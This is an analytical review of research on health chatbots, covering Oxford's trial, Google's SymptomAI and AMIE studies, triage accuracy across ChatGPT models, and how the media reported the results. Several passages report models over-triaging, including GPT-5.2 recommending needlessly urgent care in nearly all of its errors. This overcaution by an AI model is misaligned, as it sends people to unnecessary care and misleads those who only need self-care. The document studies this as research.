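Three family doctors assessed 517 of the conversations. Two of them read each transcript, with the AI's suggestions removed, and each wrote a list of five conditions. The third ranked these two lists and the AI's without knowing who had written which, then checked each list against the diagnosis the participant had reported. The doctors took turns in these roles.

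They ranked the AI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The AI's list was also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio counts only cases in which exactly one of the two lists included the diagnosis, and the AI's list was the right one in about 72 of every 100 such cases. It leaves out the many cases in which both lists were right or both were wrong, so it does not mean that the AI was 2.56 times as accurate overall. The AI's lead came from cases in which the doctors were unsure of their own lists, and they did about as well as the AI when they felt confident.

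Breda and colleagues conclude that SymptomAI performs better than board-certified clinicians, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that it is better at listing five conditions from the transcript of its own interview. The doctors could not ask questions, examine anyone or look anything up. The researchers reply that the AI also did better in the conversations with the most complete information, where doctors had less need to ask questions. This is a fair point, but doctors who conduct an interview also choose what to ask about, and in practice they can order a test instead of guessing.

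The diagnoses are another weak point. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants, or 9%, supplied a usable one, and the researchers relied on these self-reports. These participants differed little from the rest in age, sex and type of illness, but they had all seen a professional, and people whose symptoms went away by themselves often had not. Some already knew their diagnosis when they started chatting and may have described their symptoms with it in mind. Others saw the AI's list first and may have mentioned it to their doctor. Either would make the AI look more accurate than it would be for someone with a new and unexplained problem.

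The researchers also removed conversations in which the person had written fewer than ten words, and those that Gemini classified as too uninformative to assess. This is reasonable for comparing the AI with doctors, since a diagnosis requires enough information about the patient. But it excluded the people who said the least, and a chatbot for the public needs to work for them too.

Google also tested its own technology, and all the authors worked there during the research. They are making the conversations and the doctors' ratings available to qualified researchers, who will be able to check the results.

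### A better list or a better decision

SymptomAI addresses only part of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues cite that trial as a reason to test chatbots with real users, but they scored the chatbot's list and never asked participants what they thought was wrong. The closest Oxford figure is therefore the 69% of conversations in which the chatbot named a relevant condition, though the comparison is loose because the cases and scoring were different.

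Oxford participants also often left out relevant conditions that their chatbot had named. An interview might make this less common by letting the chatbot explain why one condition fits better than the others. But the interviewing versions of SymptomAI gave people five conditions, more than twice as many as the Oxford chatbots named on average, so a more accurate list could still be harder to choose from.

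The experiment also did not score decisions about what level of care to seek. The interviewing versions had instructions to recommend immediate medical attention if the symptoms clearly called for it, but Breda and colleagues did not report how often that advice was right or whether anyone followed it. Because all five groups used a chatbot, the results also cannot show that even the best version is more useful than a web search. Adding a group that used a search engine and asking all participants what they planned to do next would have addressed both problems.

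### Preparing for an appointment

Google has also tested a chatbot for people who are about to see a doctor. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. The chatbot asks about the person's health and the purpose of the visit, explains what is likely to happen, helps them decide what to raise, and ends with a summary to take along. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app to an ordinary chatbot, this one, or a version of it with shorter replies. The last two did about equally well, so the researchers combined their results.

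| Positive ratings | Ordinary chatbot | Preparation chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors: the preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors: it suited the patient's health and circumstances | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Participants: felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participants: felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Participants: were satisfied with the chatbot | 62.0% | 74.0% |

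(Three doctors rated 272 completed conversations, and participants answered a survey after 460.)

Doctors judged the medical content of all three chatbots to be similarly safe and appropriate. They rated the preparation chatbots as more comprehensive, which is to be expected because they were assessing the same steps those chatbots were instructed to follow. The ordinary chatbot ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was instructed only to answer health questions and provide a running summary.

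The participants' own ratings are more informative about the benefit, though people can feel prepared without being so. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations. A person can evidently feel confident after a conversation that a doctor considers incomplete, and the reverse. Two weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had seen a doctor and used the topics they had prepared, but received answers about only 95 conversations.

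Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people started a conversation, and the researchers then excluded empty chats, chats that were not about health, and people who turned out to be ineligible. This left 802 people and 866 conversations. The exclusions removed 58% of those who had started a conversation with the ordinary chatbot and 50% of those who had started one with a preparation chatbot. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the remaining groups may not have been as similar as random assignment would normally make them.

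Again, everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether an AI prepares people better than the printed lists of questions that doctors have long given patients. Such lists do get patients to ask more.

A Chinese trial of another system, PreA, did include patients without a chatbot. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review from October 2026, reports its results for 2,069 patients waiting to see specialists. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and sent the specialist a report with their history and suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations then took 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 without PreA. Patients also rated communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. But without PreA, specialists received only the patient's age and sex, so part of the benefit may come from having a written history before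 the consultation, which a nurse or a paper form could also provide.

### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

Google's most realistic study took place at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had patients talk to a chatbot called AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Of the 114 who began, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those also saw the doctor.

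AMIE keeps a record of the information it has gathered, the possible conditions and what is still missing, and uses the gaps to choose its next question. Before it suggests any conditions, it summarizes what the patient has told it and asks for corrections. This is a sensible safeguard against mistakes like the one GPT-4o made about the student's headache. AMIE then presents its suggestions as topics to discuss with the doctor, who also receives the transcript and a summary.

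A physician watched every conversation by video link and had to step in if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met these conditions, though a sample of this size could produce no cases even if the true rate were as high as about 3%. Physicians did sometimes add to or correct what AMIE had told patients. Brodeur and colleagues describe three such cases, including one in which AMIE mistook a past operation for an upcoming one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six in the version that *The Lancet* published in October.

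Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors read the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among its first three in 73, and among its first seven in 88 (90%). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports a match in more than half of cases, apparently counting only the first suggestion.

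The 90% figure may be slightly too high. The doctors who reviewed the records did not see AMIE's suggestions, but the doctors who treated the patients could, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE's list influenced a doctor's opinion, that opinion counted as evidence that AMIE was right. AMIE was nearly as accurate in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, so any such influence probably did not raise the figure much.

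Other doctors also compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. They found the lists similar in quality and the plans similarly safe, but considered the treating doctors' plans more practical and more economical. The treating doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical records and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Nobody showed AMIE's treatment plans to the patients.

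The treating doctors said AMIE had helped them prepare for 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read its notes and filled in a survey. Several compared the notes to those of a third-year medical student. In interviews, they said patients arrived with a clearer account of their problem, which left more time to discuss what to do. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), seems to be based on this. But the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Patients also knew a physician was watching them. Fewer than half rated AMIE as honest and trustworthy or trusted it to keep their information confidential.

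### Already going, or still deciding

A chatbot's mistakes matter much less when it prepares a patient for an appointment than when it helps someone decide whether to make one. The patients in Boston were going to see a doctor whatever AMIE suggested, and the doctor could ask about anything it had missed. A long list of possible conditions is useful when a doctor will narrow it down, but someone still deciding whether to make an appointment doesn't have that help.

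Both of Google's studies of appointments also left out most of the difficult decisions, and neither would have included the Oxford student with a sudden headache. The Boston clinic's staff had already determined that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how AMIE handles real emergencies. In the visit-preparation trial, only 13.6% of the conversations concerned a primary care appointment for a new, acute problem, and many of the others concerned a specialist visit or an annual checkup.

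Outside Google, Infermedica offers its symptom checker as a questionnaire and as a chat. Both lead the interview and use the same medical calculations. After users received advice, Infermedica asked them what kind of care they planned to seek. Marecka and colleagues report how often those plans matched the advice.

| Recommended care | Plan matched, chat | Plan matched, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
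| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Doctor's appointment, routine or urgent | 29.4% | 32.7% |
| Emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| All | 34.3% | 29.2% |

(The figures for appointments follow from the published counts for the other rows.)

The chat did better than the questionnaire when the advice was to stay at home or get emergency care, and slightly worse for advice in between. Part of its overall lead came from giving more respondents the advice to look after themselves, which most people were happy to follow. If the chat had given each type of advice as often as the questionnaire did, its overall figure would be about 32%, and its lead would shrink from 5 points to less than 3.

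Even that may be due more to the users than to the chat. People had chosen the format themselves, and many had dropped out of the chat. Of those who finished it, 31.2% answered the question about their plans, compared with 5.9% of those who finished the questionnaire. People who sit through a long chat and then answer a survey may already be more inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Assigning people to a format at random, as SymptomAI did, would have dealt with the self-selection but not with the dropouts.

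People also don't always follow through on their plans to seek care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined both the care people received after using an AI self-assessment tool and the care they had intended to seek. According to Cheng, the tool reduced people's uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Google could collect the same information about intended and actual care from users of its apps.

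Infermedica's figures also do not show which plans were right, because no doctor checked the advice. Someone who is advised to call an ambulance but has a relative drive them to the hospital counts as not following the advice, and some of the advice may have been too cautious. But after answering all of the chat's questions, about three in four people it advised to go to the emergency room planned to do something else.

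## Whether the Oxford result holds for newer models and health products

The main studies differ in the age of the model, in who described the symptoms to it and in what the researchers scored.

| Study | Model | Who supplied the information | Comparison | Outcome scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Members of the public, from a written scenario | People using their usual sources | People's choice of care and the conditions they named | Care: no clear difference. Conditions: about 34%, against 47% |
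| German trial of Ada and ChatGPT | ChatGPT in early 2024 | Researchers | Ada's users, and each person's own first answer | People's choice of care | 54.8% right before and 54.2% after; with Ada, 53.2% and 64.5% |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | GPT-4o | Medical students, who entered the whole case | Students with traditional resources | Students' first diagnosis | 77.5% right, against 32.4% |
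| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Researchers | None | Chatbot's choice of care | Under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies, or 33 of 192 with the added cases |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | People with symptoms, in an interview | A user-led chatbot | Chatbot's list of conditions | About 75% included the diagnosis, against 47% |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People with an appointment | An ordinary chatbot | How prepared people felt | 73.8% felt prepared, against 57.0% |
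| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE | Patients with an appointment | No control group | Chatbot's list of conditions | 90% included the final diagnosis |
| Deng and colleagues | 20 recent models | Simulated patients | Forthcoming and reticent patients | How well the chatbot interviewed | 7 points lower with reticent patients |

Only the Oxford and German trials scored where members of the public decided to seek care, and both used models from 2024 or earlier. The studies with newer models scored the chatbot's work or people's opinion of it. Any claim about how the public would do with a current model therefore rests on an argument, which in its simplest form has two premises and a conclusion:

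1. People did badly with chatbots because of what they told them and what they took from the answers.
2. Newer models change neither of these things.
3. So people will do just as badly with newer models.

### Where people lost the benefit

The Oxford data support the first premise well for naming conditions. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone and in 69% of conversations with people, and people wrote one down in 34%. Some of the drop came from the scoring, but the models could clearly name relevant conditions that people did not include in their answers.

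The premise is only partly true for choosing care. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, which means that much of the problem lay in their advice. A newer model that gave better advice might improve people's decisions even if the conversations were no better.

The condition figures also show how much the conversations would have to improve. People kept a relevant condition in about 49% of the conversations in which the chatbot named one, and

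0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.34.

Suppose a newer chatbot asked such good questions that it named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but people kept it no more often. The result would be

0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.47,

which is what the control group achieved without a chatbot. Better questions alone would therefore only bring chatbot users level with people who searched the web. If the chatbot named a relevant condition in 85% of conversations and people kept it in 75% of those, they would succeed 64% of the time.

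The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the two rates as independent. If a chatbot asks better questions, such as where the pain is and when it started, it can suggest fewer conditions and explain why one of them fits. That should also make it easier for users to keep the right suggestion.

Whether people keep more suggestions also depends on why they dropped them. Bean and colleagues mention aversion to technology, bias against algorithms, and chatbot designs that undermine trust as possible reasons. Someone who discounts advice because it came from a machine will probably discount a better machine's advice too, but someone who dropped a suggestion because the chatbot buried it in a list might keep it if the chatbot explained it properly.

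### What newer models change

Newer models probably ask for missing information more often. Physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant did this more often in OpenAI's comparison of 3,500 responses. Free ChatGPT users also have this model. But tests by Hua and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues show that the problem persists. Neither test included GPT-4o for comparison, so they do not show how much models have improved.

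It is harder to tell whether newer models suggest fewer irrelevant conditions. In the Oxford trial, only 34.0% of the chatbots' suggestions were relevant. OpenAI reports that, according to its automatic monitoring, the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but a suggestion can be irrelevant without being factually wrong. For example, tension does cause many headaches, but the student in the cinema would be worse off if the chatbot suggested it first.

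There is better evidence, though from doctors, that the way a chatbot presents an answer affects what people do with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without an LLM and 82.6% with one. When a physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician adopted the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% to 35%.

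Whether citations help overall depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. Suppose the model is right in 100 disagreements and wrong in 25. Without supporting citations, physicians would correct 34 answers and change 2 from right to wrong, a net gain of 32. With them, physicians would correct 77 and change about 16 from right to wrong, a net gain of 61. If the model were instead right in 100 disagreements and wrong in 100, citations would reduce the net gain from 26 to 12.

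The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have approved a source because they already found the answer convincing. The true effect of citations could therefore be smaller. Still, the result suggests that a design change could help people keep some of the correct suggestions that participants in the Oxford trial dropped, though they might also accept more wrong ones.

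The trial also weakens one of Bean and colleagues' reasons for expecting their result to generalize. They cited Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 as evidence that LLMs had not improved physicians' reasoning, and wrote that the same was true of the public. Later trials have mostly found that physicians do improve with an LLM. The early result for the public may not last either, though physicians are better placed to judge an LLM's answers.

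### Whether people have become better users

People have had two more years to practice using chatbots since the Oxford trial. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. So about 13% of American adults used chatbots for much the same purpose as the Oxford participants.

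Regular use is even more common among people who take part in online research. *Is That Clear* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, recruited 180 people through Prolific, the company that supplied the Oxford participants. Of these, 91 used generative AI every day and another 56 every week. 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when working with AI. But participants had to have completed at least 200 earlier Prolific studies, and the oldest was 48, so the study provides little evidence about older people, who tend to need more medical care.

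People may also learn less from practice with medical questions than from other uses of a chatbot. Someone who asks for a recipe soon finds out whether it works, but someone who asks about a headache usually gets better whatever the chatbot said, and so never learns whether the advice was good. The medical students in the rheumatology trial had all used LLMs before they were given GPT-4o, and they still followed it to a wrong diagnosis in one of the three cases.

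The Oxford data could provide a first test of whether practice helps, because Bean and colleagues asked participants beforehand about their experience with LLMs. If experienced users did no better than inexperienced ones in 2024, more practice since then is unlikely to have solved the problem.

### Advice about care across ChatGPT models

The advice from OpenAI's models had not improved consistently up to early 2026. Better advice might have helped people choose care even if their conversations with the chatbots had not changed. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 models the same 45 cases ten times each. As in the German trial, patients had written the cases themselves, and two physicians had agreed on the right answers. The most accurate model, at 74%, was o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works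 through a problem before answering). Newer models were not more accurate overall.

*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested whether different instructions would improve accuracy on the same cases. The table shows how often ten models were right with ordinary instructions.

| Model | All 45 cases | 30 cases for a doctor | 13 self-care cases |
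|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 90.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 90.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 13.1% |
| o4 mini | 69.3% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| o4 mini high | 68.9% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 64.0% | 87.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7% | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 80.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |

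(The other two cases were emergencies, which every model recognized every time.)

A program that told everyone to see a doctor, but not urgently, would be right in 30 of the 45 cases, or 67%. Only four of the ten models beat that, and by no more than 4 points. The program would miss both emergencies, so comparing accuracy alone understates how safe the models' advice is. But most of the models were nearly useless for deciding whether a minor problem needs a doctor at all, because they almost always recommended seeing one.

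GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o because it was more cautious. In the test by Kopka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on made 217 errors, and in 216 of them it recommended more urgent care than was needed. It sometimes sent people to an emergency room when they only needed an ordinary appointment.

Kopka and Feufel told the models to compare each case with familiar ones and to imagine what would happen if the patient followed the advice, which is roughly how experienced people make quick decisions. These instructions improved the other models but not GPT-5.2. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.6%, and accuracy on self-care cases rose from 13.4% to 29.8%.

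Kopka and colleagues also tried asking a model ten times and taking the least urgent answer. This raised o4 mini high's accuracy on self-care cases from 48% to 77%. However, making a model less cautious could also make it miss emergencies, and two emergency cases are far too few to check for this. When Kopka and Feufel tried a second set of instructions, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong advice in 4 of its 20 answers about those two cases.

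The newest model in both studies is GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested in January and February 2026. Models have become much more capable since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. Its advice about care may be better too, but general progress does not guarantee this, because a model's caution depends on how its developer trains it as well as on what it knows.

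### Psychiatric emergencies and milder cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* found the same caution outside OpenAI's models. The 15 chatbots came from eight companies and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judged 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The researchers ran most of the test in March and April 2026.

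| Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% |
| Self-care or routine care | 46.2% |

The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The margin of error is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same cases and chatbots recur in the data. In 763 of their 786 total errors, the chatbots overestimated urgency. For cases that could wait up to a week, they did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Clinicians agreed with one another less about the middle levels of urgency, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

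The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, and fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. How often the models recognized emergencies changed only slightly, rising in some families and falling in others.

The chatbots largely agreed on which cases were more urgent, but differed in where they drew the line between urgency levels. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot from its answers to one set of messages, then applied it to a differently worded set about the same cases. This improved accuracy without causing the chatbots to miss more emergencies. Developers may therefore be able to improve the advice without a more knowledgeable model, though nobody has tried these corrections on new cases.

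An LLM wrote the messages, which included every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. In the real health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected, the average message had about 18 words. The results therefore show how the chatbots judge a complete account, which people rarely give.

As in the German trial, such caution could help people who need a professional and mislead those who do not. A newer model's effect on people's overall score would then depend largely on how many of the cases require a professional.

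Some recent models still sometimes underestimate how urgently a patient needs care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best triage advice, but all three models under-triaged some cases and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk situations.

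Specialized products also differ from one another. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in Mount Sinai's main test, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, according to figures cited in the psychiatric study. OpenEvidence made all of its errors when the prompt gave only symptoms. ChatGPT Health's result may therefore not be typical of health products, but both figures rest on the same four emergency vignettes.

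### Health benchmarks for the latest models

Developers' own benchmarks show clearer progress. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional scores responses to clinicians' requests. The Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, and 43.7 for physicians who wrote their own responses with unlimited time and internet access. The software company Vellum lists more recent scores, adjusted for answer length, of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

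GPT-5.4 and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians differed by 11 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. What a company builds around a model can therefore matter more than the next version of the model. The Oxford trial tested models with nothing built around them.

But these scores are for clinicians' tasks, and about a third of the examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses. Newer Claude models do not always score higher, since Vellum lists 56.6 for Fable 5.1. Above all, the benchmark grades a response and not what a patient does after reading it, and in the Oxford trial GPT-4o did much better on its own than the people using it did.

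### What the "lower bound" applies to

Bean and colleagues anticipated the objection that their models were old. They wrote that their work "can only provide a lower bound on performance", because newer or specialized models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They added that it was unclear whether these gains would reach real users or only make the gap between benchmark scores and users' results more obvious.

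The two remarks are consistent only if the bound applies to the models' standalone accuracy (*S*) and not to the accuracy of people who use them (*A*).

Even for standalone accuracy, the claim that newer models will do at least as well as older ones is a prediction, not a guarantee. On the 45 German cases, GPT-5.2 Thinking was 13 points less accurate than GPT-4o. The best model available will be at least as accurate as the older ones, since nobody has to switch to a worse model. But most people use whichever model their app gives them.

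People using a better model might make less accurate decisions than the trial's participants did if the model is also more convincing when it is wrong, as the physicians' response to citations suggests. Real patients might also do worse than the participants. They may try harder than someone paid £2.25, but they have no written scenario to copy from.

The gap between model and user could grow from about 21 points to 56 if a model improved from GPT-4o's 64.7% to 100% while people's accuracy in choosing care stayed at about 44%. That would not make anyone worse off, because people would still choose as well as before. The benefit to users is their accuracy with a chatbot (*A*) minus their accuracy without one (*C*), and a better benchmark score does not by itself change either.

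*C* may have changed as well. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links, so people who search for their symptoms may be reading an LLM's answer without choosing to. A chatbot would have to be better than in 2024 to offer any advantage over good summaries, though the same chatbot could look more useful than it did then if the summaries are bad.

The second premise is therefore too strong, since newer models and products change the conversation and the advice. But the opposite conclusion, that better models must have fixed the problem, is no better supported. The Oxford percentages would probably be different for a current chatbot, but the available studies do not show whether they would be higher or lower.

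### Repeating the trial

Searches in December 2026 of medical journals, preprints and news found no trial that repeats the Oxford design with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is the Chinese comparison of DeepSeek with search engines, which ran in 2025 and has no published results. Amelung and colleagues reused the Oxford conversations but collected no new ones.

A repeat of the trial would need new scenarios, because the 1,800 conversations are now public as a dataset called HELP-Med, and newer models may have been trained on them. Having some participants use GPT-4o, as in the original trial, would show whether any improvement came from the newer model or from easier scenarios.

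The trial would also have to be larger to find a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement in the choice of care, each group would need about

2 × 0.43 × 0.57 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,540

responses, where 0.84 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the 80% chance. One current chatbot and one control group would then need about 3,080 responses, compared with 2,400 in the original trial. At the Oxford rate of £2.25 per person for two scenarios, the payments to participants would come to about £3,500.

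## How the trial was reported and what it was used to argue for

Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2024. They posted a preprint in April 2025, before the paper had passed peer review, and *Nature Medicine* published the article on 9 February 2026. The preprint had a sweeping title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The journal version's title is more neutral, but the University of Oxford still used the old one when it announced the publication.

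### What people said about the result

The researchers described their result in several ways on the same day. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the trial, claimed at the top of its press release that chatbots are "less helpful than search engines". Further down, Bean and colleagues said only that chatbot users did not make better decisions than people who relied on traditional methods. The university's version of the release included only this weaker claim. Bean and colleagues went further on their own web page than in either release, writing that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment".

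Reuters was more careful, reporting in The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) that asking AI about symptoms does not lead to better decisions than other methods do. The New York Times article in The Star says chatbots were no better than Google at guiding people to a diagnosis or to the next step. Science News reported that chatbots led to worse results than a Google search.

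| Claim | Naming a condition (about 34% with a chatbot, 47% without) | Choosing care (no clear difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Less helpful than search engines (Bean and colleagues, press release) | Fits | Does not fit |
| Better off with online searches or own judgment (Bean and colleagues, web page) | Fits in part | Does not fit |
| No better than other methods (The Express Tribune) | True, but too mild | Fits |
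| No better than Google (The Star) | True, but too mild | Fits |

The web page's claim only partly fits the trial, even for identifying conditions, because nobody had to rely on their own judgment. The control group's 47% combines the results of people who searched the web, used the NHS site or relied on what they already knew. Splitting the group afterward would not show which source was best, since the people who looked nothing up may have been the ones who recognized the illness.

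"Better off" also suggests that chatbots left people in more danger, which the data on care do not show. Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the trial, warned in the press release that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous" because it may fail to recognize an emergency. The advice to rest in a dark room for a possible brain hemorrhage shows that this can happen. But the control group also underestimated urgency, and the chatbot users were, if anything, very slightly more cautious. Payne also said that AI is not ready to take on the physician's role. That may well be true, but the trial compared chatbots with web searches and had no group that consulted a doctor.

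Some reports got important details wrong. Science News gave the diagnosis scores as "more than 40 percent" for people who used Google and 35% for chatbot users, which made the gap look like 5 or 6 points when it was about 13. Reuters wrote that two participants had described the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, one as the "worst headache ever" and the other as a "terrible" headache, but left out that only the first had said the headache came on suddenly. The New York Times printed both messages in full, so its readers could see the difference.

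In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post on the blog of an American family physicians' journal, Kenny Lin writes that the chatbots diagnosed correctly 34% of the time in live conversations. That was the participants' score, and the chatbots named a relevant condition about twice as often. Lin concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking questions. Better questions alone would not stop people from dropping correct suggestions. Lin also repeats a list of low-stakes uses for chatbots that includes brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, although naming possible causes is the one task on which the Oxford participants did clearly worse with a chatbot than without.

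The New York Times called the trial the first randomized study of its kind. That depends on what "of its kind" means, because the German trial of Ada and ChatGPT, which came out in 2025, had also assigned people at random. The Oxford trial was new in letting members of the public converse with chatbots and comparing these participants with others who used their usual sources.

Science News presents the patient safety organization ECRI as having come to the same conclusion. On 21 January, before the journal published the trial, ECRI named AI chatbots the most significant health technology hazard of 2026, citing problems such as invented body parts, dangerous product recommendations and unnecessary tests. Its ranking covers clinicians' use of chatbots as well as patients'.

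### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Meta and Cohere did not respond to Reuters. Meta did not respond to The New York Times either, but OpenAI did. A spokesperson said the models behind ChatGPT were now significantly better at answering health questions than GPT-4o, which the company had since phased out. According to internal data the spokesperson cited, many newer models were far less likely to hallucinate or make errors in potentially urgent situations. Current models were also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

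The last figure addresses a real weakness in the Oxford conversations, but its importance depends on the starting rate, which The Star does not give. If the older model asked a question in 5% of conversations, the newer ones would ask in 30%, and most people would still get none, whereas a starting rate of 15% would rise to 90%. All of OpenAI's evidence also concerns what its models write. Bean and colleagues had found that people did not benefit even though GPT-4o could write good answers, so evidence of better answers only partly addresses their findings.

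Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, told The New York Times that the models themselves have trouble judging urgency because they are trained mostly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make in practice. If she is right, more medical knowledge will not improve this skill much unless developers train for it specifically.

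### How many people ask

The trial was news largely because so many people already consult chatbots about their health, as its participants did. The most widely repeated figure, OpenAI's 40 million a day, has circulated in different forms. Science News reports more than 40 million health questions a day in ChatGPT, whereas Mount Sinai's researchers wrote of 40 million people. The second claim is larger, since one person can ask several questions. Neither figure shows how many of the questions were about a new symptom rather than an insurance plan or a test result.

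Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health information vary widely because the survey questions differ. In December 2025 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asked the public for evidence on AI in health care. In the background material, MHRA (2025) cites a survey in which just under one in ten people said a chatbot was the source they used "most often" for health and care. In the American poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of adults had used one for health information in the past year. Someone who usually searches the web but occasionally asks ChatGPT about health would count only in the American figure.

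### Testing chatbots like medicines

Bean and colleagues concluded from the trial that developers should test medical chatbots with real users before releasing them, much as drug companies have to run clinical trials. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, called the gap between benchmark scores and results with people a wake-up call for developers and regulators, and said tests needed "diverse, real users".

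The best argument for testing chatbots with people before release is that the Oxford chatbots would have passed cheaper tests. All three models did well on exam questions, and the simulated patients did about 14 points better than the human control group on both tasks. Only the trial with people showed no benefit. Waiting for problems to appear after release is a poor substitute because mistakes made at home are hard to see, and a company does not find out when someone its chatbot reassured goes to hospital two days later.

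Such a trial is also cheap and quick compared with a trial of a medicine. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each comes to about £2,900, and collecting the data took less than eight weeks. The researchers' time and the software cost more, but a company that sells a health chatbot could easily afford them.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a chatbot may run on a different model within months of its trial, while a drug does not change. The Oxford data were 16 months old when *Nature Medicine* published them, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that his agency's way of regulating assumes a very long development time and that AI develops much faster, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

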